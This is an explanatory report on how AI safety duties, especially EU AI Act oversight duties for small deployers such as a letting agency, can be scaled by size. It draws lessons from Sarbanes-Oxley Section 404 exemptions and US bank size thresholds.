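# Phase-in schedules and proportionality for AI safety obligations on small deployers

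## Small deployers, their duties and how rules are scaled to size

AI laws place duties on two kinds of organisation. A provider, which US state laws call a "developer", builds an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with software it has bought. Many deployers are small, and their duties, such as training someone to supervise the system and keeping its records, cost about as much for an organisation of ten people as for one of a thousand.

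Lawmakers faced this problem in securities, banking and pollution law long before AI. They have usually responded by exempting small organisations, giving them a lighter version of the rule or letting them start later. The principle behind such relief is proportionality, which means matching the weight of a duty to the size of the organisation, the risk it creates, or both.

### A letting agency and its software

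Suppose a letting agency in the European Union has twelve staff and finds tenants for landlords. It receives far more applications than it has flats, so it buys software to score the applicants. According to *Tenant Application Screening*, by the surveyors' professional body RICS, such tools check employment, income and rental history against online databases. Most return a risk score or a traffic-light rating, perhaps "medium risk" for someone with a gap in their rental history, and the property manager decides how to interpret it.

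This software is very probably a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, meaning an AI system in a use that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a credit score as high-risk when its purpose is to determine access to housing. A tool that only spots forged payslips would not be high-risk, because the Act excludes fraud detection. Having a manager read every score does not change the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose.

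An oversight duty legally requires a deployer to have competent people who monitor an AI system, review its outputs and can overrule it. The EU AI Act includes this among the deployer duties reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The agency must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. In practice someone among the twelve, say the senior lettings manager, has to understand what the score measures, notice when it goes wrong, and have the authority to offer a flat to an applicant whom the software marked red. The agency must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities.

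Article 26 contains no exemption for small deployers, but it does give a shortcut to some mostly larger ones. A bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance thereby meets the duty to monitor its AI system. The letting agency cannot use this shortcut.

The provider is responsible for most of the technical work. Before the sale, it determines whether the system is high-risk, draws up the technical documentation, sets up a quality management system and puts the product through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. VDE, a German engineering association, divides oversight similarly, with the provider building the means of oversight into the system and the deployer supplying the people who carry it out.

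A small firm might not expect that its status as a deployer can depend on who runs the software. If a credit agency runs it and sends a letting agency only the finished score, the European Commission's draft treats the credit agency as the deployer. The letting agency would have no oversight duty under Article 26, though it would be making the same decision from the same sort of score as if it ran the software itself.

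Small deployers that do have the duty seem to struggle most with proving that they comply. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes firms that have an opinion about whether their system is high-risk but no approved note recording it, and firms that offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight.

### Size and risk can point in opposite directions

The AI Act scales duties mainly by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk, and the heavy duties apply to high-risk systems. A firm that uses AI to sort its stockroom has almost no duties under the Act, however large the firm is.

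The Act also scales some duties to size, mostly for providers. After amendments in 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a provider's quality management must be proportionate to the size of its organisation. But the same provision holds every provider to the degree of rigour and level of protection that the Act requires, so it is hard to tell how much a small provider can leave out.

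Suppose a small letting agency lets 400 flats a year and scores twenty applicants for each, or 8,000 people in total. A manufacturer with a thousand staff that hires fifty people from a pool of a thousand scores only those thousand applicants. Proportionality to size would give the agency the lighter duty, but proportionality to risk would give it a duty at least as heavy as the manufacturer's.

The harm to an individual applicant does not depend on the agency's headcount. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Tenant Screening* (2026) points out that landlords in the United States can file to evict for any reason, lawful or not, and that tenants in repair disputes are regularly advised to withhold rent until the landlord fixes the problem or files. A tenant can therefore end up with an eviction filing for withholding rent over a broken boiler. Software that counts the filing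 without its context lowers the tenant's score, and an overseer with time and authority might catch the mistake.

The argument for looking at size anyway is economic. The law professor C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, reasons that the benefits of a rule generally grow with the size of the regulated firm or transaction, while part of the cost does not. Below some size the cost exceeds the benefit, and an exemption makes sense even if the rule is worthwhile overall. His model supports exemptions under every set of assumptions he tries, but the conclusion becomes more ambiguous once he adds practical complications such as the cumulative effect of regulation.

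This reasoning assumes that harm tracks size, which may not be true of software. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the European Commission argued against excluding small suppliers of high-risk AI because a small digital firm can affect millions of people. A single letting agency cannot do that. But a thousand agencies can buy the same product, which will then misread the same kind of record in all of them, and an exemption for small deployers would remove the overseer from every one. How much protection an exemption removes depends on the total effect across these agencies, which can't be judged from the number of staff at each.

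### The cost that does not shrink

A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that is the same whatever the size of the firm. Bradford writes the total cost as a fixed amount plus an amount that varies with size. In the simplest case, with *F* for the fixed cost, *v* for the variable cost per employee and *n* for the number of employees:

total cost = *F* + *v* × *n*

cost per employee = *F* / *n* + *v*

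As the number of staff *n* grows, the fixed cost per employee, *F* / *n*, shrinks towards zero, while the variable cost per employee, *v*, stays the same. For the letting agency, *F* includes working out whether the Act applies, training an overseer and someone to cover holidays, writing the notice to applicants and arranging storage for the logs. Checking individual scores is a variable cost, though it depends more on the number of applicants than on the number of staff.

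The table applies the same cost to three firms. All its figures are illustrative and are based on a cost of €10,000 a year for one high-risk system, no variable cost, and revenue of €100,000 per employee.

| Staff | Revenue | Yearly cost of one system | Cost per employee | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €1 million | €10,000 | €1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | €10 million | €10,000 | €100 | 0.1% |
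| 1,000 | €100 million | €10,000 | €10 | 0.01% |

If the ten-person firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, a cost of one per cent of revenue takes a tenth of that profit. Larger firms tend to use more systems, which narrows the gap in cost per employee but does not close it. A thousand-person firm with ten such systems pays €100 per employee, a tenth of what the smallest firm pays per employee for one system.

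The assumed €10,000 is in the range of official estimates, which are rough. A 2021 cost table, in the same file as the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, lists one-off costs of €6,000 to €7,000 and recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000 per application for meeting the substantive requirements. DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, reports a study that put the cost much higher, at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product. That total includes training data and accuracy, which are largely the provider's concern.

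Some of the cost is fixed because a firm cannot buy less than one of something. Bradford gives the example of a safety rule that requires one portable toilet for every fifty workers, under which a firm with one worker still needs a whole toilet. Likewise, the agency cannot train less than one overseer. Large firms also gain from specialisation, since they can hire a full-time coordinator for work that the owner often does in a small firm. A small firm can get some of these advantages by hiring a contractor who serves many clients, but the contractor's fee is usually fixed over some range as well.

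Evidence from real firms supports the general picture, although small firms do not spend the most per employee, as the simple formula implies they should. Researchers writing in Fortune (2024) estimated from 2014 data that regulation-related tasks take up to 3.3% of labour costs in the average American establishment. Firms with around 500 employees spent the most, about 47% more per employee than small firms and 18% more than large ones. The most likely explanation is that many rules exempt small firms or apply to them in a weaker form, so the comparison is between firms under different rules. Bradford had warned of this problem. He also warned that firms have a political motive to overstate their costs in surveys, and that agencies have a political motive to understate those costs in forecasts.

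### Six ways to lighten a duty

An exemption removes a duty entirely for some class of firm. Exemptions are the most common form of relief in the United States, where virtually every regulation exempts sufficiently small businesses, according to *An Economic Analysis of Business Exemptions from Public Policies* (Bruce, 2022). For example, the employment rules of the Americans with Disabilities Act apply only to employers with at least fifteen employees, so an American agency with twelve would be exempt.

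Tiered duties apply lighter or heavier versions of a rule to different classes of firm. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, let smaller providers use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The form is open to SMEs and small mid-caps. Under EU definitions, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and a small mid-cap has fewer than 750, and both must also fall within financial limits.

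A phase-in is a timetable that starts a duty on different dates for different firms or systems. The AI Act has one, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect only in 2028. Phase-ins are often the easiest form of relief to agree on because the duty itself stays in place.

Grandfathering exempts systems already in use when a rule takes effect, often until someone substantially changes them. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), notes that high-risk systems in use before the start date in December 2027 stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for public authorities. An agency that installs its scoring tool a month before that date could therefore use it for years without an oversight duty, while a competitor that installs the same tool a month later has the duty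 immediately. The first agency also has a reason to put off upgrades, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

A cure period gives a firm time to correct a violation before it can be penalized. For example, a letting agency that forgot to notify its applicants might have sixty days to start doing so. This suits honest mistakes in paperwork but does little for an applicant who has already missed out on a flat.

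Support through guidance, templates, training or supervised testing makes a duty cheaper to meet without removing it. The EU's AI Office, for example, must develop a questionnaire template for deployers that have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. Support lowers *F* directly, because a public body does once the work that each small firm would otherwise do itself. However, taxpayers pay for the support, and a generic template may fit a particular agency badly.

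### What happens at the line

Most of these tools need a threshold, the size or volume at which a duty begins to apply, to separate firms that get relief from those that do not. Lawmakers have based thresholds on employees, revenue, assets, number of clients and many other measures, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the level.

A notch is a sudden jump in a firm's total cost when it crosses a threshold. If the €10,000 duty in the table began at fifty staff, hiring the fiftieth employee would cost the firm that person's wages plus €10,000 a year, while hiring the fifty-first would add only wages.

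Bunching is an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold, which suggests that they are staying small to avoid the duty. If a country had far more firms with 49 staff than you would expect from the numbers with 47 or 52, a duty that starts at 50 would be the likely cause. Some of those firms might really have stopped hiring, while others might have split in two or moved staff to a contractor.

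Risk migration is the movement of a risky activity from heavily regulated firms to lightly regulated ones. If agencies with fewer than fifty staff were exempt from the duty to assign an overseer, a large landlord could hand its tenant screening to one of them, and applicants would face the same software without that oversight.

### Three questions for every relief

Relief for a small firm shifts a burden elsewhere, perhaps to the people the rule protected, to larger competitors or to taxpayers. The firm's savings are easier to count than the burden on others.

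The risk at exempt firms may have remained too small to matter, or it may have grown because business moved to them.

Whether the relief ends on time also matters, because firms that expect another postponement have little reason to prepare for the duty. The AI Act's date for software like the agency's has already slipped from August 2026 to December 2027.

That date is also why AI law cannot yet provide the answers, since nobody can have measured the effects of an EU oversight duty that has not begun. Finance and environmental law have scaled duties to size for decades and have produced long records, including company accounts, banks' reports to their supervisors, and inspectors' counts of leaks and emissions. Researchers can use these records to compare firms on either side of a threshold, or one industry before and after a rule. The second comparison is weaker because it is hard to separate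 the rule's effects from those of other changes in the same years. These fields are also an imperfect match for AI, because a failed bank or a leaking tank usually comes to light eventually, whereas an applicant rejected because of a wrong score may never learn of the error.

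## Small US listed companies and the audit of internal controls

US listed companies provide one of the longest of these records. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 concerns internal controls, the routines a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. For example, one employee makes payments and another checks them against the bank statement.

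Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's internal controls every year and report whether they work. Section 404(b) requires the outside firm that audits the company's accounts to examine the controls as well and give its own opinion, called an attestation. For example, if one bookkeeper at a small manufacturer both makes the payments and checks them, the managers might not recognise this as a weakness, or might prefer not to report it, while an outside auditor has less reason to overlook it.

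The letting agency's oversight duty is closer to 404(a), because the agency does the work itself and no auditor has to sign off on it. But most of the research on Section 404 is about the outside audit. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) reports that people in the field generally consider it the most costly provision of the Act, especially for small firms.

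### From a one-year delay to a permanent exemption

The Act did not exempt small companies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave them a phase-in. It applied to companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, which usually excludes shares belonging to managers, directors and very large shareholders. The SEC had set this threshold in 2002 to decide which companies had to file their annual reports sooner.

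| Year | What happened for companies under $75 million |
|---|---|
| 2003 | The SEC gives them until 2005 to comply with Section 404. Larger companies must start in 2004. |
| 2005 | The SEC adds a year. |
| 2006 | The SEC postpones again and splits the duty, with 404(a) due in 2007 and 404(b) in 2008. |
| 2007 | 404(a) begins. |
| 2008 and 2009 | The SEC postpones 404(b) twice more. |
| 2010 | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act, makes the exemption from 404(b) permanent. |

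The SEC had sensible reasons to delay the audit requirement for small companies. It had heard that they would pay disproportionately more, and that some of the first-year cost was a one-off for documentation and repairs that companies had put off. If larger companies went first, auditors would learn the work at those companies' expense. In 2007 the body that oversees US auditors also introduced a new standard, apparently intended to make the audit cheaper.

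Companies knew that the deadlines might move. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) quotes the SEC's remark in 2006 that the deadlines "could be further postponed". Companies that put off preparing in the hope of another delay were then not ready, which gave them a good reason to ask for one.

By 2010, no company that had stayed under the threshold had ever had to buy the audit, so Congress could end the requirement without companies having to dismantle anything or investors losing a report they already received. The managers' own assessment, the part of Section 404 that did take effect for small companies, is still in force. The postponements made the exemption very easy to grant, though Congress might have granted it anyway.

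### Audit fees and share prices on either side of the line

Peter Iliev, in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*, compared companies with floats just above and just below $75 million in 2004, when the larger ones first had to comply. Companies this close in size should be much alike, so a difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the rule. Iliev collected the floats of 301 companies by hand and noticed that some seemed to have moved below the line deliberately, which would spoil the comparison. Iliev therefore used their floats from 2002, before they could have reacted, to predict which side they would be on.

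Ewens and colleagues report Iliev's finding that Section 404 raised audit fees by 98%. Companies of about this size had paid a median fee of $135,000 before the Act, so the increase comes to about $132,000 a year. In 2004 the larger companies had to start complying with both parts of Section 404 at once, so this figure may overstate the cost of the attestation alone.

Investors seem to have expected a larger cost than the fees. Iliev also found that small companies with the temporary exemption gained about 4% in share value relative to others. For a company with a $75 million float, worth perhaps $125 million in total, that is a gain of about $5 million. An extra $132,000 a year, paid forever and discounted at 7%, is worth only about $1.9 million today. The difference might be managers' time, the cost of repairing weak controls, or an overreaction. The gain is also large for an exemption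 that was then supposed to last a year, so investors may already have guessed that the SEC would renew it.

### How companies stayed small

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied what companies did to remain exempt. They compared 806 companies that reported being under the threshold between 2003 and 2005 with 485 larger ones, and with the same 806 companies' behaviour before the Act. According to Dharmapala, the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter of the financial year. The SEC measures float on the last business day of that quarter.

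Ewens and colleagues don't find the drop in investment that would have meant the exemption discouraged the growth it was supposed to protect. They compared companies just below each of three SEC thresholds with companies just above, and checked whether any difference was also there in years when the threshold was not in force. Companies below the line had more debt, made larger payouts and released more bad news in the second quarter, but their investment and insiders' shareholdings hardly differed.

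Their comparison is probably the better guide for companies near the line, because it allows for differences that existed without the rule. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman's sample included exempt companies of many sizes, which could differ from larger ones for other reasons. The two studies agree about payouts and bad news. Borrowing carries its own risks, because small firms already tend to have high debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016).

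A 2016 study by Gao of 716 companies found that those likely to face higher Section 404 costs counted more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered their reported float without any change in the business.

### How a bulge becomes a cost

Iliev had to work around the companies that chose which side of the size threshold to be on, whereas the bunching method uses them as evidence. A company will shrink to avoid a duty only if shrinking costs it less than the duty would, so the amount of shrinking gives some indication of the duty's cost.

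Dharmapala used a computer program to collect floats from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015, and worked as follows:

1. Sort the reports from 2003 onwards into bins $1 million wide, from $50 million to $150 million, and count the reports in each bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins between $66 million and $83 million, where the threshold may have distorted them. The curve estimates how many reports there would have been in the missing bins without the rule.
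3. Subtract. Between $66 million and $75 million the curve predicts 1,121 reports, and there were 1,272, so the excess is 151.
4. Divide the excess by the number of reports the curve predicts for a single bin. That is 1,121 / 9, or about 125, and 151 / 125 is about 1.2.

The excess of companies just below the $75 million line is as large as it would be if every company whose float would otherwise have been between $75 million and $76.2 million had moved below it. The same procedure finds no bunching for 1993 to 2002, before the duty could have affected any company's float.

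This gives the amount of shrinking. To get a cost, one also has to know what it costs a company to shrink, which nobody observes directly. Ewens and colleagues supply it with a model. Companies far above the line don't bother to shrink, while companies just above it do, and somewhere in between is a company for which the two choices are equally bad. For that company,

cost of the duty = loss from shrinking to $75 million

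They estimate this company's natural float at about $94.5 million by comparing the size of the bulge in 2003 to 2007 with the years before the Act. To get under the line, the company would have to replace nearly $20 million of shares with debt. Using other researchers' estimates of how much value a company loses when it carries too much debt, they put the loss at $122,000 a year, which is also their estimate of the duty's annual cost.

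The bunching estimate is close to the rise in audit fees that Iliev found, but well below what companies told the SEC. In its survey, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median Section 404 cost of $510,000, including $150,000 for the attestation fee. Part of the gap arises because the bunching estimate subtracts anything the company gains from the audit, such as cheaper capital from investors who trust its accounts, while the survey figure does not. Some of the rest may be the exaggeration in surveys that Bradford warned of.

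The survey is still useful for showing how costs change with size. Ewens and colleagues use it to estimate that the cost of Section 404 rises by about 0.46% when float rises by 1%, so a company with ten times the float pays a little under three times as much. The cost is partly fixed, and falls between the pure *F* and pure *v* × *n* cases of the simple formula. Scaled by the same estimate, the $122,000 becomes about $82,000 for a company with a $40 million float. That is 0.2% of float a year, against 0.13% for the larger company.

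*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024, published version) estimates that each of three sets of SEC rules costs companies near the relevant threshold 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. For the median listed company, it estimates a total cost of 4.3% of market value, with a range of 2.1% to 6.3% depending on how the estimates are extended to companies far from any threshold.

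### When bunching misleads

The method assumes that without the rule, the distribution of companies would be smooth across the threshold. The evidence for this is good, because the bulge does not appear in the years before the rule or around placebo thresholds, where no rule applies.

The dollar figures are much less secure. In the formula that Ewens and colleagues use, the loss from shrinking rises roughly with the square of the amount a company has to shed. They put that amount at nearly $20 million, while Dharmapala estimates $1.6 million for 2003 to 2009. Substituting his figure and changing nothing else gives a cost of about $1,000 a year, which is about a hundredth of their result and far too low for an audit that added over $100,000 to fees. Much of the difference probably comes from companies that could not respond or had no reason to. Ewens and colleagues try to correct for these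 companies, while Dharmapala averages over every company near the threshold.

An earlier version of Dharmapala's paper shows the same fragility. Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, found a larger bulge and derived a one-off equivalent cost of $4 million to $6 million. The lower figure comes from subtracting two large numbers:

cost = $132 million − ($76.7 million / 0.6) ≈ $4 million

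The first number is the estimated value of the marginal company without the rule, and 0.6 is the share of such a company that outsiders own. The cost would be about $6 million if that share were 0.61 and zero if it were 0.58. The final version of the paper gives no dollar cost.

Ewens and colleagues also assume that companies shrink by borrowing. If a company can instead get under the threshold by relabelling some shareholders as insiders, shrinking costs almost nothing, and even a trivial compliance cost would produce a bulge of companies just below the threshold. If shrinking is very expensive, even a high compliance cost might produce no bulge, so a small bulge is weak evidence that the compliance cost is small.

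Bunching also can't isolate the effect of the audit, because other rules change at the same threshold. Until 2007, a company that crossed $75 million became subject to both parts of Section 404 and to earlier filing deadlines. From 2008, it also lost the right to make shorter disclosures.

Since 2005, a company whose float has crossed $75 million has kept its duties until its float falls below $50 million. This spares companies from switching back and forth as their share price moves, but it makes the first crossing more costly. Some companies under $75 million therefore already have the duty and gain nothing by staying below that level. Dharmapala excludes 1,508 annual reports from such companies from the final analysis.

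A company might also stay small because its insiders don't want an auditor looking closely, and the estimated compliance cost would then include their reluctance. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found no sign, on the standard measures, that companies avoiding the threshold were worse governed. This is some reassurance, but the possibility is important to rule out for any rule meant to expose problems.

Of the 151 excess reports in the bulge, 146 fall between 2003 and 2009 and only five between 2010 and 2015. The most likely explanation is that auditors and companies learned to do the work more cheaply. Companies may also have stopped worrying about stricter future rules, or those most determined to stay small may have outgrown the threshold. After 2012, a new exemption also made the threshold irrelevant to many young companies. If costs did fall, the original plan to let small companies start later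 was working, and Congress made the small-company exemption permanent at about the time the reason for it was weakening.

### What investors gave up

The best evidence for the exemption comes from the first years of the audit requirement. Audit fees roughly doubled for the companies it covered, their share prices fell relative to those of exempt companies, and some companies rearranged their finances to avoid the audit. This was a real burden for a company with a float of $40 million.

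*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) uses exempt companies' reports on their own controls to compare the audit fees saved with the harm to investors from weaknesses that managers miss or leave out. The savings are easier to measure because listed companies disclose what they pay their auditors. Measuring the harm requires a model, since a company that wrongly reports good controls files the same kind of report as one that has them. The paper therefore uses a prediction model to estimate how likely it is that an exempt company has misreported.

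Such an estimate depends on how well the model identifies companies with bad controls. But undetected weaknesses do cause harm, because nobody fixes them and people go on buying the shares at a price based on the assumption that the accounts are sound. The bunching studies do not count this harm, because they measure only what the duty is worth to the company. Coates and Srinivasan's 2014 review of the research found the evidence on the Act's overall effect on society inconclusive.

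Investors have some protection that a rejected tenant lacks, because they can see that a company has no attestation and pay less for its shares or refuse to buy them. Some exempt companies buy the audit voluntarily, presumably because investors value it. Voluntary audits help less with the companies that most need one, since a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer.

### The exemption keeps growing

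After 2010 the relief spread to much larger companies. The JOBS Act of 2012 created the "emerging growth company", a newly listed company with less than $1 billion in revenue, a limit since raised. Such a company is exempt from 404(b) for up to five years, or until its float passes $700 million. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with annual revenue under $100 million and a float below $700 million. Companies responded to the new threshold as they had to the old one. Ewens and colleagues find bunching under $700 million from 2012 onwards and none before.

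In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, under which only "large accelerated filers" would need the outside audit. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, the float threshold for that class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, and a company would need five years of public reporting to enter it, up from one. The SEC estimates that the exempt share of public companies would grow from 64.6% to 80.8%, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026, so the $75 million threshold still applied.

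*More Big News* (2026), a post on a securities-law blog, reports that under the proposal the SEC would calculate float from the average share price over the last ten trading days of the quarter. This should fix one weakness of the old threshold by making it harder for a single day's price, or a well-timed piece of bad news, to determine a company's duties for the year.

The SEC mainly argues that lighter rules will persuade more companies to list, and that this will more than make up for the lost disclosure, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The research gives this argument little support. Ewens and colleagues estimated that without Sarbanes-Oxley, a venture-backed private company's yearly chance of listing would have been 0.96% instead of 0.95%. The difference is small partly because many of these companies were small enough to be exempt anyway. Removing every regulatory cost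 the researchers measured would raise the chance to 1.4%, and those costs explain about 7% of the fall in listings since 2000.

Accounting firms have a financial stake in the outcome. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that US firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal in its current form, counts about 1,600 companies that would no longer need the attestation. If the two figures cover the same companies, the average saving would be about $250,000 a year, a small sum for a company with a float of $1 billion.

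Some of the companies that would become exempt are very large. GE Vernova, an energy company with 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, already has auditors attest to its controls. Georgiev calculates that it would become exempt because, since separating from General Electric, it has reported under its own name for less than five years. The SEC points out that the companies still covered would make up the vast majority of the market's value. Georgiev replies that the existing rules protect investors in each company, not only the market as a whole.

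Georgiev's broader objection is that the proposal would let a company keep the relief for as long as it stayed below the new threshold. Congress designed the 2012 relief as an on-ramp that lasted five years at most, or less if the company grew too large.

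## Size thresholds for US banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

US banking law also scales duties to size, but banks in its lighter tiers can be very large. Unlike the research on listed companies, its record includes a catastrophic failure in one of those tiers. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023 with more than $200 billion in assets, five years after Congress raised the threshold for the strictest rules.

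### From two thresholds to four categories

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set two main thresholds for banks. Both are based on total assets, which for a bank are mostly loans, bonds and cash.

Once a bank reached $10 billion in assets, it had to run its own stress test every year, estimating how much it would lose in a severe recession. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to examine it, and federal rules capped the fees it earned when customers paid by debit card.

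At $50 billion, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had to apply a stricter set of safety rules to the company that owned the bank. Labonte, in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, describes these rules as one pillar of the Act's answer to banks that were too big to fail. The Fed ran its own stress test on these companies, and they had to plan how to wind themselves up if they failed. They also had to meet a liquidity coverage ratio, which compares what a bank could quickly turn into cash with what its customers and lenders might withdraw:

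liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets / expected outflow in a 30-day crisis

The largest and most international banks had to keep this ratio at 100% or more. Other companies above $50 billion had a version set at about 70% of the full requirement and calculated it monthly instead of daily, according to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*.

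In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed apply the stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The law also exempted banks between $10 billion and $250 billion from running their own yearly stress tests. It kept the $10 billion threshold for consumer examinations and the cap on card fees.

In 2019 the Fed used its discretion to create four categories. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* lists them as they stood in March 2026, and the table adds two of the duties that differ between them.

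| Category | Which banks | Fed stress test | Liquidity coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system | Every year | Full |
| II | Assets of $700 billion or more, or over $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Full |
| III | Assets over $250 billion, or over $75 billion on certain other measures of risk | Every year | Full or reduced |
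| IV | Other banks with more than $100 billion | Every two years | None for most |

The categories reflect a bank's risk as well as its size, so a bank with $150 billion in assets can fall into Category II if enough of its business is abroad. The regulation chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of SVB lists the five indicators as total assets, cross-border activity, off-balance-sheet exposure, nonbank assets and short-term wholesale funding. None of them measures how fast a bank is growing or how many of its deposits exceed the deposit insurance limit, so SVB's two most unusual features had no effect on its category.

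### What compliance costs a small bank

In the St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), the economists Dahl, Meyer and Neely published their first measurements of the compliance burden on community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets. They used a survey by state bank supervisors to calculate compliance costs as a share of each bank's noninterest expense, which covers wages, buildings, software and all other spending except interest. The share was 8.7% at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

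The economists then pooled the survey's 2014 to 2016 data, which covered more than 1,000 banks. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* gives results of nearly 10% for the smallest banks and just over 5% for the largest group, with an average of about 7%. The ratio between the smallest and largest banks had fallen from about three to one to about two to one.

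These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the cost is fixed. A bank with $3 billion in assets is sixty times the size of one with $50 million. If noninterest expense grows in step with assets and the share spent on compliance halves, the larger bank spends thirty times as much on compliance. Compliance cost then rises by about 0.83% for each 1% increase in size, compared with the 0.46% that Ewens and colleagues estimated for Section 404. Bank compliance seems to be mostly a variable cost, with a fixed part that matters a great deal to the smallest banks. If a $50 million bank has noninterest expense of $1.5 million a year and spends a tenth of it on compliance, that is $150,000, or about the cost of two employees.

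All the banks in the survey are below the $10 billion threshold, so exemptions distort this comparison less than they distorted the comparison across all American establishments. But the bankers estimated their own costs and may have overstated them.

The St. Louis economists also found that banks that spent more on compliance did not get noticeably better ratings from examiners, according to Banking Exchange. This could mean that much of the spending is wasted, or that banks in trouble with their examiners spend more to catch up. In the most recent year of the data, 85% of bankers said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their bank. If many of them sell, a rule that is too heavy for small banks reduces their number.

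### Waiting below the line, then jumping over it

Larger banks can respond to a threshold by staying under it. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) applied the bunching method to the Dodd-Frank thresholds to estimate regulatory costs. The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than those banks reported, the same pattern as in Section 404.

The notch also gives banks a reason to cross in one leap. Banks told Reuters that passing $100 billion can cost tens of millions of dollars a year, for compliance staff, risk systems and reporting, according to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese financial newspaper's summary of the report. Suppose the cost is $50 million and a bank earns 1% a year on its assets:

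- at $99 billion it earns $990 million
- at $101 billion it earns $1,010 million − $50 million = $960 million
- at $110 billion it earns $1,100 million − $50 million = $1,050 million

The bank is worse off until it reaches $104 billion in assets, when the profit on the extra assets covers the cost of the duty. The quickest way to reach that size is to buy another bank.

The evidence from the $10 billion threshold fits this reasoning. Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, in *Bright Lines*, compared banks approaching $10 billion in assets after Dodd-Frank with similar banks before it. Those approaching the threshold were significantly more likely to buy another bank, paid more for it and chose larger targets. They also grew more slowly as they neared the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and earned a lower return on their assets during that time. Their growth then sped up as they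 crossed. A threshold meant to spare smaller banks therefore pushed some of them to merge into larger ones.

Something similar seems to have happened at the higher thresholds, though the evidence there is thinner. In early 2025, five regional banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion line and another six were just below $100 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). These counts don't prove bunching without an estimate of how many banks one would expect at those sizes. Mergers were also rare. 证券时报 cites data showing that banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in ten years.

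### Raising the lines with the economy

A threshold fixed in dollars becomes stricter over time, because inflation and growth push banks over it. According to a Risk Quantum analysis, *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, nominal GDP had risen 41.8% since the Fed last set its thresholds. A bank that had $75 billion in assets in 2019 and kept pace with the economy would now have about $106 billion, which would put it in Category IV even though it had become no more important.

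In January 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, proposed adjusting thresholds in line with nominal GDP, Banking Dive reported. According to Risk Quantum's figures, this would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $250 billion threshold to about $355 billion, and move five banks out of Category III.

The Fed's March 2026 capital proposals tie the extra capital charge for the largest banks to GDP and various other thresholds to consumer prices (Federal Reserve, 2026). Over long periods GDP usually rises faster than prices, so indexing to GDP lets more banks stay below the thresholds. Fed governor Christopher Waller, quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, argues for GDP because a bank's systemic importance depends on its size relative to the economy. That is a good reason to use GDP for the highest thresholds, but a weaker one for a threshold that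 exists because small banks can't afford a duty, since what they can afford depends on wages and prices.

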